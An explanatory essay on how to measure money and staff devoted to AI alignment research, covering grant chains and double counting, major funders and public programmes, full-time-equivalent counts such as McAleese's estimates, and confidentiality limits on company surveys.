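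Climate statistics already come in more than one version. The OECD's "climate-related" totals for donor countries count whole projects, so they are higher than the "climate-specific" totals that donors report to the UN (*Climate data Q&A*, 2024).

Reporting both the broad and narrow figures makes the choice of rule harder to miss, and a wide gap between them shows that most of the claimed effort comes from mixed-purpose work. A company would probably still advertise the broad figure and its critics the narrow one. The narrow figure is harder to inflate, because the company has to show that it would not have funded the project otherwise. It also suits a regulator who prefers to count all mixed work as capabilities research.

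Work on robustness, misuse or fairness would count toward these figures only if the project also had a stated alignment aim. The rest of that work would go on separate lines for other AI safety research.

Comparing figures over time requires keeping the same rules or recalculating the earlier figures. NIH (2026) changed its method to reduce double counting, which lowered some of its 2025 figures without any real cut in funding. For categories whose figures changed by 2 percent or more, it recalculated the figures for the two previous years.

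Measured growth can also come from classifying projects that were previously left unexamined. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* estimates that climate aid from individual donor countries rose from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022, counting projects marked "significant" at 40 percent of their value. But the amount of aid that donors had not screened for climate aims fell from $37.4 billion in 2009 to $4 billion in 2021, so some of the increase probably came from better screening. The OECD leaves the score blank for projects that nobody has assessed, to distinguish them from projects that were assessed and didn't qualify. An AI company should likewise report how much of its research it has not yet classified.

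## Following money from philanthropy and government to those who do the research

Measuring spending on alignment research requires first deciding which projects count, then finding out what each one cost. Most published amounts come from funders, who announce grants as they make them, but statisticians prefer spending reports from those who do the research.

An organisation that does research, known as a performer, knows how much of its money it has spent on research and how much is still in the bank. A funder knows how much it gave, but if it made a general grant to a group that also trains students and briefs politicians, it may not know how much of the grant paid for research. Funders also can't report research that performers pay for out of their own income. But collecting figures from performers means finding them all and persuading them to answer, and a non-profit with ten staff may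 not keep separate accounts for research. Grant announcements are easier to collect, so counts of alignment money tend to start with them.

### Spending and transfers

National research totals count in-house spending, which the OECD calls "intramural expenditure". It covers wages, materials, a share of overheads, and any buildings and equipment bought for research that year. A non-profit that buys $3 million of chips for research records all of it in the year of purchase and leaves out later depreciation. If it rented the same computing power for three years, it would record each year's rent.

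A transfer is money that one organisation gives another for research the recipient does. It should be counted in the recipient's research spending, not the payer's. If an alignment group hires a contractor to work on the group's project, the fee is part of the group's spending. If the group pays another laboratory to run a separate project and lets it decide the details, the OECD would usually treat the payment as a transfer. It would treat a subsidiary's payment towards its parent company's research the same way if the subsidiary gets no research in return.

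The OECD does not count giving out grants as research. It excludes the cost of raising, managing and distributing research funds, whether a ministry or a charity does this work.

### A chain of grants

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a regrantor, an organisation that takes donors' money and chooses smaller grants with it. The regrantor passes $8 million to a university, which passes $2 million to a non-profit for part of the project. Adding the three grants gives $20 million, but the research costs only $8 million:

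| Organisation | Received | Passed on | Other costs or unspent | Spent on its own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantor | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million | $0 |
| University | $8 million | $2 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Non-profit | $2 million | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Total | $20 million | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |

Counting only the foundation's original grant would give $10 million, which is closer but still a quarter too high. The regrantor may have spent the remaining $2 million on staff or kept it for next year's grants.

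To reconcile performers' figures with funders' figures, statisticians can draw up a table with a row for each funder and a column for each performer. Say a government agency also pays for $3 million of research at the university and $1 million at the non-profit:

| Original funder | University | Non-profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Government agency | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
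| Total | $9 million | $3 million | $12 million |

The performers' reports fill the columns, and the statistician then compares each row with the funder's own records. The foundation's books show $10 million, but the table shows only $8 million. Investigating the $2 million gap leads the statistician to the regrantor. Tracing money to its origin is the hard part, because the non-profit may know only that its grant came from the university.

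Real alignment funding has many of these chains. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for small public grants, lists 13 funders and warns that the same money may appear under more than one of them. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund's own total for the same period was $7.05 million, which presumably includes that money, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Manifund says such overlaps shouldn't change the overall picture much. This is probably right for the total, since one very large funder dominates it, but it would be wrong for the smaller funders alone.

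A funder can prevent some double counting in its own accounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund once found that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had recommended money for projects which the fund or its sister organisation had already paid. It counted that money once in the total recommended, under Lightspeed, and once in the total distributed, under whoever had paid it.

### Philanthropic funders

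A funder's announced figure may be a pledge (a promise of money, sometimes with conditions), an award (an agreement with a particular recipient) or a payment. Spending on research is a separate step that comes last and may take years.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, shows how far a funder's commitments can exceed its payments. According to a September 2026 report in *Inside Philanthropy* that Manifund cites, the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. Those figures cover all its programmes, including research on diseases. In June, the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had published no list of them by 1 November. That programme covers biological and cyber threats, AI's effects on young people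 and the safety of AI models, so alignment could receive anywhere from a small share to most of the money. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is an estimate.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations), and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures are for awards, many of which last several years.

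Two of its recent grants show how far the total awarded can exceed a year's spending on alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. The grants total at least $138 million but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. Epoch's work is mostly not alignment research, and excluding it leaves roughly $35 million a year, a quarter of the amount awarded, if Redwood spends its grant evenly and entirely on research.

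The same adjustment can be made roughly for the whole portfolio. If half of each year's awards paid for work in that year and half in the next, Coefficient's awards would support about $676 million of work in 2026:

(351 + 1,000) / 2 ≈ 676

If each year's awards lasted three years instead, the figure would be about $506 million:

(168 + 351 + 1,000) / 3 ≈ 506

Even the lower figure may be too high for 2026, because Coefficient Giving made $352 million of its commitments in August and new organisations need time to hire. Both figures also include the security and fieldbuilding work.

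Coefficient's public grants database gives different totals again. For 2025, Manifund found $324 million in the fund for AI and $85 million in a fund for global catastrophic risks, for a total of $409 million. Changes to the database had lowered the second fund's total by $12 million in two weeks, apparently because grants get new dates or categories after publication. The database also omits some of the biggest awards, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads.

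Coefficient Giving also advises donors other than Good Ventures, and it directed more than $200 million from them in 2025 across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If those donors also report their gifts, the money will appear twice in a list of funders. For 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* puts Coefficient's expected AI grants from Good Ventures at around $1 billion, plus money from dozens of other funders.

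The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its headline figures are the amounts it recommends that they give. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that they were expected to distribute $34.9 million for 2025. The main round of 2026 reached $63.1 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million of it.

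Such recommendations are hard to predict and can change after they are announced. *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10 million to $20 million for the round's main track, and the total was $13.5 million. A smaller track on freedom was estimated at $2 million to $4 million but reached $31.2 million. In October, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one recommendation it had already announced. The fund also uses matching pledges, which its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes as promises to match other people's donations. If nobody else donates, the matching money is never paid.

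Much of what the fund supports is not research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each recipient to one or two causes based on its website, and put 86 percent of the 2025 money under AI. That share covers organisations concerned with AI in any way, and Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and certification for data centres as well as technical controls.

Other safety funders mix research and advocacy in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's grants for 2025 totaled $7.1 million, including $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1 million to HITRECORD, a media company. Some AI safety money goes directly into elections, as Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Campaign spending may affect how safely companies build AI, but it isn't research, so it doesn't belong in a count of alignment research.

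In 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, awarded a little over $10 million to 27 AI safety research projects, mostly at universities. Manifund guesses that the foundation will award $20 million in 2026, but by 1 November the foundation had not named any winners from that year's three calls for proposals.

The funding figures in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2025 total leaves out two funders that have no figure for that year. Both totals cover AI safety in general and combine awards, recommendations, targets and guesses. The tripling therefore shows that funders plan to give far more, but not that three times as much research is under way.

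### Public programmes

The usual funder-side statistic for public money is government budget allocations for R&D, the amounts a government sets aside for research. These are plans, and they may differ from what research organisations in the country spend because some of the money may go abroad, arrive late or never arrive. The standard budget categories don't include AI safety, so anyone who wants a figure for alignment has to look at individual programmes.

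The UK's AI Security Institute does research, tests companies' models and advises the government, so counting its whole budget would overstate its spending on alignment research. Its Alignment Project is a better starting point because it exists to fund such research. The project has more than £27 million, including private money from Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, among others. Manifund found no published figures for how much each backer gave. An estimate can therefore count the project once as a pool, but it can't separate out the British taxpayers' share, and avoiding double counting would mean subtracting an unknown sum from the other funders' totals.

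The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, has a similar mix of research and testing. It works on AI Forge, a joint programme of the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI Forge pays for university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its second call offered awards of about $1.5 million over one year, so ten awards would total about $15 million. If each of the three agencies listed the programme in full, adding up their figures would count the same money three times and give about $45 million.

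National science funders also support alignment through ordinary computer science or psychology grants that are not labelled as alignment, so spending on named programmes like AI Forge gives only a lower bound on public funding. Finding the other grants requires classifying every project in a funder's portfolio, as British medical funders do. European Union funding is also complicated to track because its research programmes run for seven years and pay many of their grants to consortia. One partner coordinates the project, receives the money and passes shares on to the others, as in the chain of grants in the worked example.

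| Funder or programme | Amount | Kind of figure | Period | How much is alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Awards | Often two or three years | Part; also security, training and data on AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million in 2025, $63.1 million in 2026 | Recommended grants | Yearly rounds | Part; also policy and advocacy |
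| Schmidt Sciences | Just over $10 million in 2025 | Awards | One set of 27 projects | Nearly all safety research, some of it alignment |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million for AI resilience | Awards in preparation in June 2026 | Not announced | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Pooled fund, partly private | Not tied to one year | Most or all |
| AI Forge | About $1.5 million each | Awards on offer | One year | Part; also robustness |

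### University funds and donated resources

Funders' lists miss some research. In many countries, the government gives universities a block grant for both teaching and research, which statisticians call general university funds. A professor who spends one day a week on alignment may need no other grant, because the block grant already covers their salary and office. Statisticians count the government as the funder of this work and the university as its performer. They usually estimate the amount of such work from surveys of how academics divide their time.

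Spending that doesn't appear in any grant database could be large compared with the smaller grant programmes. If 200 academics each spent a fifth of their time on alignment, and a full-time researcher cost $150,000 a year, this unrecorded work would cost $6 million a year.

Universities also top up the grants they receive. The Foresight Institute's latest call for safety projects caps overhead at 10 percent. If a project has $100,000 of direct costs and $40,000 of actual overhead, a grant with that cap pays $110,000 and the university covers the other $30,000. The university would then correctly report $140,000 of research spending, and the funder would correctly report $110,000.

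Some support is given in kind. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers applicants office space and compute as well as funding. The OECD values research costs at the price the buyer pays, after any subsidy, so read literally, its rule would value free compute at zero. But the OECD lets statisticians estimate a market value for free premises, provided the owner doesn't count the same cost. Treating donated compute the same way seems sensible, because a group uses the same amount of compute whether or not it pays for it.

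Donated compute is hard to price. In October 2026, Nvidia promised compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's fund. But the value presumably reflects what Nvidia or its partners would charge, and a researcher with $50 million in cash might spend much of it on salaries. Credits are even less like cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service for training models. A researcher who uses half of a $50,000 grant has received at most $25,000 of compute. An estimate could avoid part of the problem by recording donated chip-hours alongside their dollar value.

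Access to models is even harder to price. If a company lets outsiders study an unreleased model, that access has no market price, although the research might be impossible without it. Listing such access separately is probably better than inventing a value.

### Gifts by company staff and the risk of a crash

The largest potential sums would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock market listing, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund.

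Those are pledges of shares, with no date for most of the giving and no fixed amount for AI safety. Pollard reports that charities hope to steer some of the money to causes such as global health and animal welfare, and that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Once the giving starts, the money may pass through an employee's charitable account, an adviser and a regrantor before reaching a researcher, so the same dollar could be counted several times.

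Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that this projection covers all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If 2 percent went to alignment research, that would be $800 million a year, but nobody knows the percentage. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new funding could take years to give out because there are too few people to choose and oversee the grants. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own growth.

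The funding could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. He collected comments from about five people who know the field. One quoted an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. These are rough guesses, but an 80 percent fall in value would cut the founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion.

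Other donors might not make up the difference. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. Stan also sees a problem for independence, because outside scrutiny of the AI companies increasingly relies on money that rises and falls with their valuations. One of Chen's commenters was less worried, reasoning that funding might matter much less if AI stalled.

A crash would reduce pledges at once and awards within months. Spending by those doing the research would probably fall later, as multi-year grants ran out, so measured research spending could still be rising while money for future research was disappearing.

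## Counting the people who do alignment research

A count of people is better evidence of how much alignment research is under way than a list of grants, because a grant produces no research until somebody starts work on it. The people doing it are hard to count because they include engineers, managers, students and part-timers as well as full-time researchers, and many of them don't work for an alignment organisation.

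### Who counts as research staff

The OECD sorts research staff into three groups by the work they actually do:

- Researchers create new knowledge, theories or methods. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project belong here too.
- Technicians carry out technical tasks, such as running experiments or preparing programs, usually under a researcher's supervision.
- Other supporting staff help a project directly, like an accountant who works only for one research team.

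Whether someone counts as a researcher depends on the work they do, not on their job title, degree or seniority. This helps when counting staff at AI companies, where "member of technical staff" can mean almost anything. An engineer counts as a researcher if they design an experiment on deception, but as a technician if they keep the experiment running on somebody else's instructions.

The count depends heavily on which groups of staff it includes. American universities had the equivalent of 525,960 full-time research staff in the 2024 financial year, of whom 209,336 were researchers, according to *Imputed amounts for FTEs, by personnel function*, a table from the US government's science statistics centre (NCSES). If alignment had the same mix, a count of all its staff would be about two and a half times as high as a count of its researchers.

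Research staff can be internal, meaning employed by the organisation that does the research, or external, such as consultants who take part in its projects without being its employees. A contractor who joins an AI company's alignment team therefore counts as the company's external staff, and the agency that supplied the contractor should not count them. Volunteers count only under strict conditions, which include having skills comparable to an employee's and making a contribution that the project needs.

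Doctoral students do a lot of academic research, and the OECD counts them as researchers if they are paid to do research for their university. Unpaid students may count as external staff if they contribute to the university's projects. Students who do only independent research don't count, even if they have a grant.

Nobody can count as more than one full-time equivalent (FTE), however long their hours, and people who spend less than a tenth of the year on research (about 20 working days) normally don't count towards either the FTE total or the headcount. The fractions multiply, so someone who has a 40 percent post for half the year and spends 60 percent of that time on research counts as 0.12 FTE. The OECD prefers FTEs for comparing countries, partly because a person with research jobs at two organisations appears twice in a headcount.

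### From academic posts to research time

Statisticians can use time-use surveys, which measure how academics divide their time, to convert academic posts into full-time equivalents (FTEs) of research. The OECD recommends surveying the academics themselves, rather than university administrators, at least every five years.

Norway's latest survey of this kind covers the academic year 2024–25. Gunnes and Wendt (2025) report in *Ingen uke er gjennomsnittlig* ("No week is average") that professors spent 29 percent of their working time on research and another 8 percent on applying for research money. Research fellows, who are mostly doctoral students, spent 68 percent on research.

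Statistics Norway multiplies the number of full-time posts in each group by the group's average research share. For a department with 10 professors and 20 research fellows, the calculation is:

10 × 0.29 + 20 × 0.68 = 16.5 research FTEs

Earlier Norwegian surveys counted grant applications as research, which would add another 0.8. Getting a figure for alignment would also require knowing what share of the department's research is alignment. If it were a quarter, the department would have about 4 alignment FTEs. National time-use surveys don't collect this information, but a survey of machine-learning departments could.

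The answers depend on memory and on who replies. Norway sent its survey to all academic staff and 43 percent responded. An earlier survey, for 2010, got only 24 percent, too few to calculate research shares in the detail the statistics required. NCSES had to estimate 23 percent of its total for American universities. So official figures also involve a good deal of estimation, but the statisticians publish how much they estimated.

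### Stephen McAleese's estimates

Nobody has surveyed alignment researchers in this way. The most widely used figures come from Stephen McAleese, who listed AI safety organisations and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs for 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs for 2025, or 1,100 altogether.

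The non-technical total covers governance, policy and advocacy, so little of it is alignment research. The technical total is a closer measure, but it covers AI safety more broadly. His 2025 list has 68 active technical organisations with 620 FTEs, about 126 of them at organisations he classes under evaluations, AI security or forecasting. Excluding those leaves roughly 490, which is probably a little too low for alignment because some evaluations check whether models pursue the aims their developers intended.

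In 2025, McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's website. He estimated each organisation's number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications, and describes the final figures as intuitive guesses. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), Anthropic (40), the research organisation Apart Research (40), METR, which evaluates AI models (31), and Google DeepMind (30).

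The 2025 estimate has no error range, and it needs a wide one. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the field at 400 FTEs, with a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) systematically searched 403 consulting organisations for people with the skills for machine-learning research, and its estimate of 1,121 people still had an 80 percent interval of 252 to 3,165.

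McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the 2025 data and estimated that technical FTEs had grown by 21 percent a year since 2010. But he assumed that each organisation had always been its current size, so he counted 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

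For his 2022 model, he instead assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding. The model gave a growth rate of 28 percent and predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 22 percent below the number he later found.

The headline figure for technical work rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26 percent a year. Some of that rise comes from a better search, since the 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations and the 2025 list has about 40 that were founded by 2022. But the field also grew. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 620 FTEs.

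### What readers corrected

Readers found that some counts were too high and others too low. In 2022 they persuaded McAleese to drop two organisations that had no full-time non-technical researchers, and to raise his estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI from 5 to 10 each. In 2025 a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. Apart Research was on the technical list twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Another version of the count has 604 active technical FTEs instead of 620.

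The most important objection was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people doing AI safety research. Some staff at these organisations do other work, but the critic expected safety researchers elsewhere to outnumber them. McAleese agreed that many people outside the organisations contribute.

Nobody seems to have published a newer full count in 2026. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, still uses McAleese's figures. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says it commissioned more recent estimates, which remain unpublished. He is fairly confident, from his knowledge of the organisations, that the number of people working on misalignment is "thousands rather than tens of thousands".

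Indirect evidence also suggests that 1,100 is too low. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time AI safety roles. If McAleese's total were right and both counts used the same definition, about nine in ten people in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. BlueDot may be using a broader definition, and some of its participants will have started work after McAleese finished counting, but I doubt that these differences fully explain such a high share.

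### Who is missing

**Academics.** University groups account for about 130 of the 620 technical FTEs. In a comment on *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese says he suspects academic safety research has grown faster than the new organisations. Roytburg and Miller's coauthor network had 4,564 authors with at least two papers on AI safety or ethics. If half of them spent a fifth of their time on safety, that would be about 460 FTEs. Some of these authors work at organisations already on the list, and others may have left the field, so the 460 can't simply be added to the total.

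**Company staff outside safety teams.** The list has 90 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. McAleese looked for teams that work on safety full-time, so he would have missed an engineer on a product team who spends part of the year making a model follow instructions more reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates very roughly that the top AI companies have 5,000 researchers. If alignment took 5 percent of their time on average, that would be 250 FTEs, nearly three times the 90 on the list.

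Under the OECD's rules, the count depends on how the 5 percent is spread. If 500 people spend half their time on alignment, all 250 FTEs count. If all 5,000 spend 5 percent of their time, nobody reaches the usual threshold of 10 percent of the year, and the official figure would be zero. For alignment, I would drop the threshold for FTEs and keep it for headcount, since small contributions from employees of a large company can add up to more FTEs than a whole non-profit has.

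The technical list has one clearly Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or under 2 percent of the total. A reader pointed out that even Chinese groups that describe their work as AI safety were missing. Searching in English for organisations known to the English-speaking safety community is unlikely to find most of them.

**Fellows.** Training programmes pay people to do supervised safety research, often for a few months. 80,000 Hours reports that two organisations that run such programmes expect about 2,000 AI safety research fellows to go through training in 2026. If each fellowship lasted three months and half the time went on research, that would add 250 FTEs. The other half would be education, which research statistics leave out. Some fellows are also doctoral students or do more than one fellowship, so a headcount would include them twice.

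The 2022 count put independent researchers in a separate group of about 80 people, along with some academics and trainees. McAleese compiled this group partly by checking who had written for an online alignment forum in the previous six months. The 2025 list names only a couple of individuals. The OECD leaves out people who do research on their own time, which makes sense for hobbyists, but an estimate should include researchers who live on alignment grants, even if they have no employer.

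### Estimating the people on no list

Adding more organisations to the count will never show how many people are still missing. Census agencies have the same problem with residents who don't return a form. Some use dual-system estimation, in which they carry out a separate survey after the census and check how many of the people surveyed also appear in the census.

Suppose one list of alignment researchers has 600 names, another has 400, and 150 people are on both. The second list works as a test of the first. The first list contains 150 of the 400 people on the second, or 37.5 percent, so it presumably contains about 37.5 percent of the whole field. The field would then have 1,600 people:

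600 × 400 / 150 = 1,600

Together the lists name 850 different people, so the method implies that another 750 are on neither.

Estimating the number of alignment researchers from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. In this field, the lists will often violate that assumption. A person who writes for an alignment forum is more likely than most to have done a safety fellowship, while someone on a product team may have done neither. The same well-connected people then appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

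To see how much this matters, suppose there really are 1,600 researchers, half of them inside the AI safety community and half outside it. The first list catches 60 percent of the insiders and 15 percent of the outsiders. The second catches 40 percent and 10 percent. Within each half, being on one list has no effect on being on the other:

| | Insiders | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
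| On the first list | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| On the second list | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| On both | 192 | 12 | 204 |
| Estimate | 800 | 800 | 1,176 |

The lists are the same length as before, but now 204 people are on both and the combined estimate misses more than a quarter of the field. Doing the calculation separately for insiders and outsiders gives the right answer, so it helps to split the lists by employer, country or type of work. But the estimate for outsiders then depends on just 12 people being on both lists. If that number had happened to be 8, the estimate would be 1,200 instead of 800. And if some people have no chance of being on either list, perhaps because their employer doesn't let them publish, the estimate will leave them out however the lists are split.

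The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one list comes mostly from universities and the other mostly from companies, because few people will be on both. Failing to match names has the same effect, and could easily happen with researchers who publish under different spellings of their names. In the example with 150 people on both lists, finding only 120 of them would raise the estimate from 1,600 to 2,000.

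A better second list would come from asking a random sample of machine-learning researchers whether they do alignment research and how much of their time they spend on it. This list would be independent of the safety community. Dual-system estimation only counts people, so the survey would also provide the time shares needed to convert that count into FTEs. If the 1,600 people spent an average of half their time on alignment, they would amount to 800 FTEs.

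### Asking the companies

Outsiders can sample academics, but AI companies know much more about their own staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and the consequences. Two of them would also help count alignment researchers. Under the proposal, companies would track these measures but not necessarily publish them, and could share sensitive figures only with auditors or government officials.

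One measure is the number of AI researchers at each company, broken down by team and seniority. The count would exclude business and legal staff and people who build products on existing models. Personnel departments already have most of this information, and outsiders can estimate some of it from sources such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues would also record how performance varies between researchers, with salaries as one possible proxy.

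Headcount can change because of funding, the job market or a new strategy, regardless of any change in automation. Publishing salaries could also cause public criticism and awkwardness between colleagues.

Another problem with counting alignment researchers by team is that teams change. 苗 (2026) reports in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* that OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved its six members to research and product teams. A count by team would show a loss of six people, even if they all kept doing the same work. It would show a gain if a company renamed a product team "alignment".

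The other measure is how researchers divide their time. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to recognise what is on a researcher's screen and sort it into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings and reviewing the output of AI systems. This would avoid relying on memory, as the Norwegian survey does, but it has drawbacks of its own:

- It misses thinking away from the computer, and can't tell how much mental effort an hour of work took.
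- Time spent is a poor guide to the quality of the work.
- Researchers differ in skill and in the problems they work on, which makes their hours hard to combine.
- The records could reveal a company's strategy, and employees may object to the monitoring.

The biggest drawback of these categories for alignment is that they describe tasks rather than their purpose. An hour of debugging looks much the same whether the code is for an alignment experiment or for a more capable model. To count alignment work, a company would have to link each hour to a project and classify the project by its main aim.

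It should then report the mean share of time, because the median could be badly misleading. Chan and colleagues ask for both the mean and the median. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 80 work on alignment full-time, 200 spend a tenth of their time on it and 720 do none. The median share is zero. The mean is 10 percent, and multiplying it by the headcount gives 100 FTEs. Counting only the alignment team would give 80.

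## What company surveys and accounts can show

Governments already make companies report their research spending. In the United States, the main survey has been the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD), which is mandatory for for-profit, nonfarm businesses with at least ten employees. *Useful Stats*, published by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows regional innovation policy, puts total spending for 2024 at $765 billion, up 6.9 percent from 2023.

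That growth rate implies a 2023 total of about $716 billion. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* had first reported $722 billion, with $635 billion from the companies' own funds and the rest from outside funders. Such revisions are normal, and some result from changes in how companies report. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* mentions that some respondents made such changes during the 2023 survey.

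The survey treats AI as a technology that any industry might work on. NCSES's *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Impact on Employees* uses the survey's answers for 2021 to compare AI research at companies of different sizes. Those answers predate ChatGPT, so they are too old to provide a total for alignment research today. The survey also doesn't appear to split AI research any further, so a study of deception would be in the same category as a project to make a chatbot faster.

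According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*, the survey ended after the 2024 survey year and its questions moved to the Annual Business Survey, so a question on AI safety would now belong there. Some of that survey's topics change from year to year (NCSES 2026), so a few safety questions would fit. The answers would come late, though. NCSES released the results for 2023 in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the year ended.

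### Why the government might withhold the answer

A statistical agency promises companies that nobody will be able to work out their individual answers from what it publishes. Publishing a total can break that promise if one or two companies account for most of it.

Suppose four companies report spending $60 million, $35 million, $3 million and $2 million on alignment research. If the agency publishes the total of $100 million, the second company can subtract its own $35 million and learn that the largest spends at most $65 million. This estimate is within 10 percent of the true figure, close enough to be useful to a rival.

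Many agencies use the p-percent rule to catch such cases. They withhold a total T if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two largest answers. The left side is what the smaller companies spend, because their spending is all that hides the largest company from the second largest. Here it is $5 million. If p is 10, the right side is $6 million, so the agency withholds the total. Agencies usually keep their value of p secret, since knowing it would help a rival narrow down a withheld figure.

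The agency would also have to withhold either the figure for all AI research or the figure for AI research other than alignment. Otherwise, readers could subtract one from the other to get the alignment total.

A real survey question about safety spending might pass the test. McAleese counted 40 full-time-equivalent safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, and 20 at OpenAI and Meta combined. If spending were proportional to staff, the remainder after removing the two largest answers would be half the size of the largest, far above a 10 percent threshold. But spending could be much more unequal than staff numbers because of compute, and the American survey's domestic total would leave out Google DeepMind's research in London.

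If the total fails, the agency could widen the category. Suppose it added robustness research, and two more companies reported $4 million each. The remainder would rise to $13 million and the agency could publish a total of $108 million, but that total would no longer measure alignment alone. The agency could instead publish a range. If the range were $80 million to $120 million, the second company would learn that the largest spends at most $85 million. But a range that wide would hide annual growth of 10 or 20 percent.

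Or the agency could ask for consent. Canada's Statistics Act, for example, lets the national agency disclose a company's information if the company agrees in writing. In the example, the largest company's consent might be enough. That company could still subtract its own $60 million from the total and learn that the second company spends at most $40 million, but this estimate is 14 percent too high, which is far enough off to pass the test.

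If the largest company also announces its own figure, as it might if it is proud of its safety work, anyone can work out that the other three spend $40 million between them. The third company can then subtract its own $3 million and conclude that the second spends at most $37 million, which is within 6 percent of the true figure. The second company would therefore have to consent too.

### Accounts, tax credits and the Frascati definition

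A company willing to answer a survey would still have to decide which of its figures to report. Its financial accounts show investors the year's costs, its tax return includes as much as the law lets it claim, and the OECD's *Frascati Manual* covers the resources used for research within the organisation. All three exclude routine testing and require an attempt at something new, but they treat costs very differently.

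Under American accounting rules, a company generally records research costs as expenses when they occur, including the cost of research it hires others to do. If it buys equipment that it could also use for other purposes, it spreads the cost over the equipment's life.

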